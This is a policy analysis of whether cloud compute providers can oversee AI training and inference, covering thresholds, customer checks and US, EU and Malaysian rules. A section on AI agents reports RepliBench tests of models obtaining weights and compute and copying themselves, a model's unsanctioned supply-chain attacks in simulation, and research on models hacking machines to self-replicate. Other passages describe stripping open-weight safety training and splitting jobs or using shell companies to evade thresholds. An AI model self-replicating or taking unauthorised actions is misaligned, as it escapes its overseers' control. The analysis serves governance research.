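| A developer avoids safety law | Yes, where the law starts at a compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Probably, for a large job at one provider |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Seldom beforehand, sometimes afterwards |
| An AI agent obtains compute without permission | Not for one copy | Yes | Once it has left its developer's systems | Doubtful |

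The first case is a foreign company that rents advanced chips because a government has barred it from buying them. The government objects to the company having the capability, so safeguards at other developers don't address its concern. The provider's task is relatively easy, since it needs to know only who the tenant is, not what the tenant is computing. Brokers, front companies and data centres in third countries can make even that difficult. Oversight in this case mostly delays the company's access to the capability. In the longer term, Sastry and colleagues worry that a country cut off from compute has more reason to build its own supply chain, and that a government relying on denying chips would then lose its leverage.

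The four premises fit together best when oversight is used to catch a developer avoiding safety law. Such a developer might train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without reporting it. Authorities now rely heavily on developers' own reports, and Heim and colleagues point out that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. A provider's billing records would give the authority a second number to compare with the developer's.

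Even so, a shrewd developer would stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a companion to the hardware study, lists four ways to do that, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further for some purpose), reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or have the finished model do more computing for each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. There may also be few outright offenders to catch, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to sell it, and a regulator can then ask how the company trained it.

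Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, for free. Developers don't monitor how people run these models. Basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and a developer can't fix a flaw in copies it doesn't host. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. This is very strong support for premise 3, but the work didn't require a large cluster, and the GPU's provider would see a small job like those of its other customers.

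Premise 1 can become true again when the harm depends on volume, such as when a fraudster runs thousands of copies at once. In other cases, a provider can help mainly after the harm has occurred. If investigators trace a harmful service to a server, the provider can shut it down and identify who paid for it, much as web hosts do with illegal drug markets. This requires good customer records, and a compute threshold would not help.

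### An AI agent that obtains its own compute

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out a task over many steps. One fear is that an agent might copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and keep running there. It might get those computers by renting them.

The UK AI Security Institute uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test models for the necessary skills. Its published trend covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, which fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and staying there. RepliBench includes simplified versions of passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. Each model tried each task ten times, and its score is its average success rate across the tasks. The best model of early 2023 scored under 5%, and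 by summer 2025 two models had scored over 60%.

A model that scores 60% could have a much lower chance of escaping, because in a real attempt it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). In the tests, the best models did well at obtaining money and compute but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access, so their chance of completing the whole sequence was probably even lower.

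The tests may also understate what models can do. The Institute often could not fine-tune the models, did not give them as much computing time as possible, and did not always build custom software around them. An agent that could retry after a failure would also do better than the multiplication suggests. The Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

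Those conclusions are about models released by October 2025. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks are not self-replication, but they are evidence about whether a model will take unauthorised actions. RepliBench doesn't measure that, because it tests only ability.

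The uneven results weaken the case for trying to stop such an agent through the rental market. Customer checks apply at the stage where the models already did best. A size threshold would miss the agent, since one copy needs so little hardware. The agent also may not need to rent at all. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models can copy themselves onto vulnerable machines by breaking into them, which leaves no customer record. Providers could do more at the last stage, by noticing that a machine is running something its customer never ordered and cutting it off. But that is ordinary computer security, and they have good reason to do it without a new law.

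### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that well-known companies run the biggest jobs, and that five American developers use more than a third of all AI compute. A regulator who wants to know what OpenAI is training can ask OpenAI, and a law requiring it to answer truthfully would be more useful for this than reports from a provider such as CoreWeave. A direct duty on developers can also cover things that no provider can record, such as how carefully they test their models. This argument seems right, but provider records would still help regulators check developers' answers and notice developers they hadn't thought to ask.

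Their second point is that smaller models can do harm, and that training compute is becoming a worse guide to which ones can. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They distinguish improvements in a model from improvements that people add afterwards. A user can let a model compute for longer on each question, or give it better tools, better instructions or special assets such as classified data.

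These additions can be large. In one of their examples, a small open-weight Qwen model matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, by using a new method that applies more compute to each answer. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Ansari finds that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code do not cover inference. Hooker, another critic cited by Ansari, thinks the relationship between training compute and risk was never stable.

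This is a strong argument against training thresholds, but a weaker one against overseeing compute in general. Longer answers take more chip time, which many users will rent. Goemans and colleagues include cloud governance among the measures they want to add, and they expect rules about models to remain useful. Someone who accepts their argument should therefore take more interest in rented inference, although inference is also the kind of work that users can most easily split across many small rentals. Better tools and instructions are even harder to govern through hardware, because they cost little and spread freely once somebody has worked them out.

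Governments may not be able to oversee inference. Ansari rated twenty possible mechanisms and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are mostly one person's ratings, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also reports Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made control through compute partly obsolete, since their users need not go through a few large clouds. A point from Gomes, also cited by Ansari, favors overseeing compute: if governments restrict open-weight models but leave hardware alone, the risk moves elsewhere.

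Finally, sceptics worry that counting chips would take regulators' limited technical staff away from testing models and helping hospitals and banks prepare for attacks. Because compute is easy to count, regulators may be tempted to measure it instead of something more important. There is some evidence that this has already happened, because lawmakers set a compute threshold for training and left out inference, when people use the finished model. The worry applies more to a programme to classify every workload in every rented cluster than to a duty on providers to know their largest customers, which would take little of a regulator's time.

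## How large a cluster or a job must be to count

A rule requiring providers to know their largest customers must define "largest", and there is little agreement on the definition. One draft treaty would set the threshold for monitoring at about 16 H100s, while President Biden's revoked executive order set its threshold at 50,000 or more. These thresholds were written for different purposes and also measure different things.

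A capacity threshold applies to what a group of chips could compute each second. A total-operations threshold applies to the computing that went into one model, however long it took. A simple formula connects the two:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve on a real job. It is well below 100% in training, because chips often wait for data or for each other.

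A capacity rule leaves out time, so it can miss a small cluster that runs for long enough. At 40% utilisation, 700 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 14 months. A total-operations rule can miss a large cluster that is used only briefly. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a week, nearly three times as many, performs less than 5 × 10²³ operations at the same utilisation, far below the threshold of any AI law that starts at 10²⁵.

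The choice also affects who can apply the rule. A cloud provider knows how much capacity it is renting out when it signs a contract. It usually can't say how many operations went into a model, because only the tenant knows which jobs contributed to which model. Laws based on total operations therefore put the duty on developers, while laws based on capacity mostly put it on companies that sell or rent out chips.

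### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The table converts each threshold into H100s. For thresholds set in total operations, it gives the number of H100s that would reach the threshold in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The last three rows are treaty proposals by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, which Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | In H100s | Status in early December 2026 |
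|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Total operations | 10²⁵ | 3,250 for 90 days | In force |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Total operations | 10²⁶ | 32,500 for 90 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Total operations | 10²⁶ | 32,500 for 90 days | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Capacity and network speed | 10²⁰ operations a second, with links above 100 gigabits a second | 50,500 at 8 bits; 101,000 at 16 bits | Revoked in January 2025 |
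| US AI Diffusion Rule | Chips supplied to one customer in a year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | Rescinded in November 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | Capacity available to companies from certain countries | More than 12 million TPP | 758 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues | Capacity | 16 H100s (monitoring) | 16 | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | Capacity | 10¹⁷ operations a second (licence); 10¹⁹ (ban) | 100; 10,000 | Proposal |
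| Aguirre | Capacity | 10¹⁸ operations a second (licence); 10²⁰ (ban) | 1,000; 100,000 | Proposal |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these rules in place.

EU law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate models itself (European Commission, 2025). In practice, the threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first.

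The Commission also uses a much lower figure to decide whether the rules for general-purpose models apply at all. Its *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models* puts it at 10²³ operations, for models that can generate language or certain kinds of media. About 33 H100s could perform that many in 90 days. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't estimate the original compute and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds come from guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

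The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power a customer could receive each year without a licence, rather than how much it could hold in total. The limit was 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, according to the National Law Review (2026). Over two years, a customer could have accumulated about 3,400 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The government stopped enforcing the rule before any customer could do this.

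Most of the treaty proposals set both kinds of threshold, and how the two combine matters more than either number. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ operations and for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under their capacity limit would need about eight years to reach the training limit. Aguirre proposes the same training limit but a capacity limit ten times higher, so an unlicensed cluster could reach it in less than ten months. Aguirre's scheme would therefore depend much more on developers' honesty about what they had trained.

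Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limits. They would monitor training above 10²² operations and ban it above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not practically break the ban with one unmonitored cluster. But 758 H100s, the size at which the remote-access rule starts, could reach it in 39 days.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12 million. On 16-bit numbers, each H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations a second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the total is:

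758 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little under a quarter of the EU's threshold. The same calculation for newer chips, using TPP figures from the National Law Review, gives:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Their operations in 90 days | Chips needed for 10²⁵ in 90 days | Chips needed for 10²⁶ in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,250 | 32,500 |
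| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,430 | 14,300 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,430 | 14,300 |

The fourth column is the same for the first three chips because their TPP is proportional to their speed on 16-bit numbers. The B300 differs because its high TPP appears to come from 4-bit arithmetic. It is about as fast as a B200 on 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trains at 16 bits reaches the export threshold with fewer B300s than B200s and gets less total training from them.

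Precision also affects the other kind of threshold. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each operation counts the same towards the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer that trained entirely at 8 bits would need only about 1,625 H100s to reach that threshold in 90 days, if utilisation stayed at 40%. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

A provider also cannot tell from billed chip-hours alone whether a customer has crossed the threshold, because the number of operations depends on utilisation. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, about 7 million H100-hours yield 10²⁵ operations. The same hours would yield 5 × 10²⁴ at 20% utilisation or 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 60%.

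The export threshold is also physically small. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks exceed 12 million TPP. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the new threshold as a very small cluster's worth of compute, low enough to cover large inference deployments. In ChinaTalk's model, only clusters of more than 2,000 chips are useful for training frontier models.

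### Who shares the 12 million

The threshold is a precise number, but it is unclear whether it applies to each customer separately or to all customers from restricted countries combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as compute for "a" company based in a restricted country, and advises operators to track each customer group. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) uses the plural, "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rented 100 H100s in the same data centre, none would come near 758 H100s, but together they would have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would add their use together until BIS clarified the rule.

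An older control depends on a company's share of a data centre's compute, whatever the amount. In BIS's view, exporting chips for a Chinese company has needed a licence since 2023 if that company is the data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its compute. A Chinese company that rents 300 of a site's 400 H100s therefore falls under the older control but is far below 12 million TPP. If it rents 1,000 of 10,000, it is above 12 million TPP but outside the older control.

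A&O Shearman also notes that the transition terms for existing customers apply to a "significant volume" of compute, a term BIS does not define. The firm thinks it reasonable to expect this to include anything above 12 million TPP. Providers can be less certain about smaller arrangements.

### Better algorithms and bigger models

Even if everyone agrees on what to count, the right threshold changes over time, because better model designs, training data and learning methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability needs. If that requirement halves each year, a model that first took 10²⁵ operations to train can be matched two years later with 2.5 × 10²⁴, which a cluster of 758 H100s can complete in a little over 90 days. If the requirement falls to a third each year, that point comes after about 15 months. These rates are illustrative, and actual progress differs between abilities and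 is hard to measure.

The largest developers keep using more compute. If the amount used for the largest model keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold in three years. A threshold that only the largest model crosses today would then have to be 64 times higher to single out the largest model.

This explains why experts give lawmakers opposite advice. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that treaty thresholds will have to come down as algorithms improve. They can both be right, because a regulator that wants to watch the few most capable models should raise its threshold as the leading models grow, while one that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability rare should lower it. The EU's presumption is about models that match the most advanced ones, so the case for raising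 its threshold seems stronger. A ban on models that can help design weapons would need a threshold that falls.

Hardware progress is a bigger problem for a rule written in chips or megawatts than for one written in operations or TPP, which already account for faster chips. By TPP, 10,000 B300s are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, so a fixed limit of 10,000 "advanced chips" would allow much more computing power each time Nvidia released a faster one.

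### Computing that a training count can omit

A training count also depends on when training ends. In the early 2020s, the main stage was pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text or other data. Developers now spend much more on later stages than they did then. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Goemans and colleagues say these later stages have become increasingly critical and resource-intensive since late 2024.

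A count that stopped after pre-training would miss later training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the model would appear to be below the EU threshold even though its total was 1.2 × 10²⁵. European and Californian rules address much of this problem. The EU's guidelines count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, a process called distillation, the EU guidelines also count the larger model's compute, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by shrinking a model this way.

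Inference is harder to include in a compute threshold. A company that runs 3,250 H100s for 90 days to answer difficult questions performs 10²⁵ operations, but none of them count as training compute. According to Goemans and colleagues, this gap matters more now because reinforcement learning has made models better at using extra time on a question.

Giving a language model software tools adds almost nothing to any count of operations. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

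Models that keep learning while people use them would complicate this further. Most current models do not, but if developers made continual learning reliable, a model's total training compute would rise for as long as it was in service. A model released below the 10²⁵ threshold could then cross it years later without any single training run that looked large.

Capacity thresholds are better at covering inference, because they count a chip whether it is training a model or running one. The remote-access rule could therefore apply to a Chinese company that only wanted to run a finished model, while the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not. But a capacity rule also covers a lot of harmless inference. BIS has exempted compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products or videos, as long as they do not generate new content.

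### Dividing a job

A developer needs 3,250 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. If it rents 650 from each of five providers, each provider supplies 10.3 million TPP and runs about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that checked only its own records against a threshold of 12 million TPP or 10²⁵ operations would find nothing to report. The EU's rules would still require the developer to add up the whole job, but the authorities would have no record from any provider that contradicted a false total.

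Until recently, dividing a training job among sites in this way would have been very inefficient. The chips must regularly combine their updates to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes, which takes 112 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips spend more than 90% of their time waiting.

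Distributed training reduces this delay by having each site work through many steps on its own share of the data before the sites merge their results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites in this example would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 112, losing only about 2% of their time. Compression can also make the messages smaller. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more operations to get an equally good model. One slow or broken site can also delay the others.

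In 2025 and 2026, public projects used such methods to train language models with tens of billions of parameters on scattered machines connected over the internet. Those runs used far less compute than the largest single-site runs, so they are weak evidence that anyone could train a leading model this way. They are better evidence that jobs of around 10²⁴ operations could be distributed, and a developer might divide a job of that size to stay under a low threshold. Reinforcement learning is particularly easy to divide, because many machines can attempt problems separately and send back only the results. Large companies also train across several of their own campuses, but they can afford very fast private links.

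Executive Order 14110 might have missed a cluster whose two halves were joined by a slow link, because each half could have fallen below its threshold. The threshold applied only to machines with network links above 100 gigabits a second, which made sense when a large job needed fast connections throughout. The remote-access rule adds up "linked data centers" regardless of connection speed, including sites that share workloads, balance resources or replicate data over a digital connection. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the test as whether the sites operate as a single pooled resource.

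This deals with one provider that spreads a customer's machines over several buildings. It is less clear what happens when a tenant rents from five unrelated providers and connects the machines with its own software. The sites might work as one pool without any of their operators knowing. Even if BIS counts the sites as linked, each operator would need to know about the tenant's other rentals to discover that its site was part of a larger cluster.

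### Lower, adjustable and shared thresholds

The simplest response is to set the provider's threshold well below the size of job that matters. If providers had to report any customer that used 10²⁴ operations, a developer that wanted to perform 10²⁵ unnoticed would have to split the work among more than ten providers. This would make evasion harder, but providers would also have to report many more customers. About 325 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and highly valued startups often run thousands. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover any customer with two ordinary servers, and many university laboratories.

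Lawmakers can also make thresholds easier to change. The EU's Act lets the Commission update the 10²⁵ figure but, as Ansari points out, has no formula for when or by how much. The remote-access rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments on it until 18 January 2027. A fixed schedule would be more predictable than either, but nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, so it could easily be wrong within a few years. Regular reviews seem better, provided the reviewers have recent measurements of what models can do with a given amount of compute.

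To catch a divided job, someone also has to add up use across providers. Egan and Heim, in a proposal that Ansari describes, would have each provider keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A public authority could then combine the totals. In the example with five providers, it would receive reports of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations from each, which add up to 10²⁵. But it could combine them only if all five reports named the same customer, and a developer willing to split its job could also use a different company to rent from each provider.

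## Identifying customers and reporting large users

Adding up a developer's use across several cloud providers requires each provider to know who its customer is. Banks have long had to identify their customers too, and most proposals for compute borrow their know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Heim and colleagues also compare compute with banking, and point out that far fewer companies can supply the computing for a leading AI model than can offer banking. That makes KYC look fairly easy at the very top of the market. Further down, a customer that needs a few hundred GPUs can choose among some 200 providers, and the problem looks much more like the one banks face.

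### A check, step by step

Suppose a new corporate customer asks a neocloud for 1,024 H100s for 90 days. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the order is worth about $5.5 million. No single law sets out a full check of such a customer, but the proposals and the rules for banks together contain eight steps.

To verify a customer's identity, the neocloud first compares the company's name, address and registration number with an official register. It also confirms that the person signing the contract is authorized to do so, much as a bank does when it opens a business account. These checks cost little and catch careless impostors, but a genuine registration proves only that the company exists.

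The next step is to identify the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the rule for American banks. (FinCEN is the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.) Since 2018, banks have had to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. They record each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number. A compute provider would also need to know where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, because US export controls on chips depend on that.

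The neocloud then asks what the GPUs are for. Banks ask about purpose so that they can recognise a transaction that doesn't fit, and a neocloud can do the same without reading any code. If the customer says it will answer chatbot requests but then runs one job on all 1,024 GPUs for six weeks, the provider has a reason to ask questions. Egan and Heim's 2023 KYC proposal, as Ansari describes it, also covers the customer's key personnel, which seems sensible because few people have run a training job of this size.

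The neocloud can also check a customer's identity at no cost by looking at where the payment comes from. If the money comes from a bank account in the customer's own name, a bank has already verified the holder. If $5.5 million comes from an unrelated company or a cryptocurrency wallet, the neocloud can't rely on a bank's verification of the customer and should find out why the payment was made that way.

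How much identification and reporting is worthwhile depends on how much compute a customer orders. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is illegal to split a deposit to stay below that threshold. Compute has no accepted threshold, and proposals start as low as 16 H100s. Under Egan and Heim's running total of chip-hours, a customer that started with 64 GPUs and kept adding more would eventually get the full check.

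Whatever it learns about a customer, the neocloud keeps records of the documents, the logins, the hardware used and how long it was used. Heim and colleagues consider these records especially important if the work was unlawful, because the developer may not have kept proper records of its own.

Reporting is a separate duty. Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, many records would stay with the provider until it found a violation or received a warrant, though a regulator might want to know about a very large training run immediately. American banks report large cash transactions and suspicious activity to FinCEN. No US agency appears to have the job of receiving such reports about compute, so a neocloud suspicious of a customer would have to work out for itself whom to contact.

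Finally, the neocloud can refuse the order, supply fewer GPUs until the customer answers its questions, or close the account later. Heim and colleagues compare the milder measures to a bank holding a payment for review. But a customer loses little when its account closes if it has already copied its finished model elsewhere, whereas a bank can sometimes recover stolen money.

In practice, what neoclouds ask customers depends mostly on how they sell compute. A self-service provider will typically open an account for anyone with an email address and a payment card, and some marketplaces take cryptocurrency. Acceptable-use policies typically forbid crime, attacks on other computers and breaches of export or sanctions law, but customers agree to them by ticking a box, which doesn't verify their identity. A customer that reserves thousands of GPUs for several years gets far more scrutiny, because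 the neocloud's lenders depend on its payments. But this scrutiny assesses whether the customer can pay, so a well-funded front company might pass more easily than an honest startup with no revenue.

### Four roles for a provider

Egan and Heim's scheme covers customers' identities and how much compute they use. Egan and Heim later worked with colleagues on a wider proposal that would give compute providers four roles.

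| Role | What the provider does | How feasible Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft, and its own sites from attack | Feasible against opportunists, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
| Record keeper | Keeps information about customers and their use of the hardware | Highly feasible, and providers already do much of it |
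| Verifier | Checks identities, and whether the work matches what the customer declared | Likely feasible for identity and for broad types of job, but not for training data or safety tests |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but impossible for one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

A government could adopt some of these without the others. Record keeping is passive and close to what billing already requires, but verification takes more work. Suppose a developer has used 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year and says it trained ten models with 2 × 10²⁴ each, so that none reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Its provider could check whether the hardware ran ten separate jobs or one long one. Heim and colleagues would allow spot checks, like selective tax audits, for less risky work and keep continuous monitoring for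 the riskiest.

One enforcement proposal, which requires no inspection, is for the provider to withhold GPUs until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a planned training run. This should work well with an established developer that would have filed the notice anyway. It would do little about a customer that denied planning such a run, unless the provider could infer the type of job from hardware readings, which is a separate technical problem.

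A provider is also a weaker enforcer when it depends on one large tenant for much of its business, as CoreWeave has done, because it then has a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation from that tenant. Governments could counter this by making the provider's own business depend on enforcing the rules. Heim and colleagues suggest two ways to do this for security rules, and either could also support the provider's other roles. A government could register providers, as the US charters the banks that may take insured deposits, or attach conditions to a provider's licence to buy advanced chips.

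The US Bureau of Industry and Security already makes customer checks a condition of certain chip exports to China. Its January 2026 rule requires the recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

### What became of the American rules

President Trump issued the first American order on identifying cloud customers, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021. It addressed "malicious cyber-enabled activities" by foreigners, who could rent American servers and attack from them, rather than AI training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that the order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of infrastructure as a service. The order also let Commerce exempt some providers and restrict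 service for people or places associated with attacks.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added provisions on AI. Besides the reports on very large clusters, it called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a single rule covering both orders' requirements for cloud providers.

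The proposal covered any "United States person" selling computing on which customers could run software of their choice. It included both dedicated and shared machines, so bare-metal rentals and virtual machines would have counted. An inference service with a fixed set of models probably would not have been covered. Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme and be responsible for its foreign resellers' compliance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, Commerce could also have imposed special measures to restrict malicious users' access to American cloud services.

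Commerce took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn it since. The revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the mandate for the AI-training reports. Order 13984 seems to have survived, so Commerce could probably still finish the identity checks, but for now neither the checks nor the reports are required. The checks never got beyond a proposal, so Ansari goes too far in writing that Order 14110 imposed them on cloud providers and in calling this a functional precedent.

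In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried another approach. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* added a "red flag", a circumstance that obliges a company to ask more questions before it goes ahead. The flag applied to anyone who rented out computing to help train certain advanced models for a company headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. BIS was concerned that the finished model would leave the United States, so the flag could have applied to data centres inside the country. BIS never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

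California's legislature also passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large clusters to collect a customer's identity and business purpose before selling them enough compute to train a model the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California law now in force covers developers instead of compute providers.

### What a neocloud on American soil must report

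A neocloud in Texas therefore appears to have no general federal duty to identify its customers or report the largest of them. The remote-access rule does not seem to change this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exemption, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale likewise interprets the licence requirement as covering hardware bound for a foreign country.

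If a Chinese startup rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, it gets access to about 31.7 million TPP, well over the rule's limit of 12 million, so someone needs a licence. Yet the rule seems to require nothing if the startup rents the same number in Texas, where the chips have never left the United States.

The Texas neocloud still may not serve people or companies under US sanctions, and it must respond to warrants and subpoenas and report child sexual abuse material. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning to anyone who supplies advanced chips or services to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms. BIS treats such training, wherever it happens, as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company that sees a red flag should ask questions but does not have to file anything.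 An American customer with no foreign owners could rent 50,000 GPUs without raising a red flag.

Treating Texas and Malaysia differently is defensible because American investigators can get a court order against a company in Texas and send agents to the building, which they can't do in Malaysia. But they first have to suspect somebody, and without any reporting they may have no reason to.

### Europe and Malaysia

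The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the company that develops the model and offers it under its own name. A cloud company that rents out the hardware is not a provider, so it does not have to report a tenant's training run, even one that crosses the EU's threshold.

Heim and colleagues note that an EU directive requires energy reporting from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is roughly 400 H100s and their servers. Operators must report installed power, energy consumption, data traffic and what they do with waste heat, but not who their customers are. This is at least evidence that small operators can cope with regular reporting. The EU may add duties for cloud companies later, but its Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal when the European Commission (2026) cited it in a communication on cybersecurity.

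Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This could help with sites such as the one at Nusajaya, whose owner does not appear in Epoch AI's data, but it would not show who rents the chips.

### A shell company, a reseller and a divided order

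Suppose the company that wants 1,024 H100s is a front for a developer that wants to stay anonymous. It registered eight weeks ago and has a real address and a director hired from an agency, so it passes the identity check. The true owner holds 40% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, an indirect stake of 24% (0.4 × 0.6), which is just under the 25% threshold that banks use. Banks also require the name of someone who controls the company, but here the customer can give the hired director's name.

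A neocloud could ask customers to name every owner in the chain, however small the stake. Overseas data centres now have a reason to do so, because the remote-access rule calls for checks on customers' "direct or indirect ownership or control". A front company can still lie or list a relative as the owner, and a neocloud can't compel anyone to produce documents.

The later steps work better against this customer. It is eight weeks old, has no engineers or product, and a third party is paying the $5.5 million. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they are a good reason to refuse. The neocloud's decision may depend on the market. GPUs were so scarce in the autumn of 2026 that it could have rented the machines to someone else the same day. In a slump, a small provider with loan payments due would be more inclined to believe the director.

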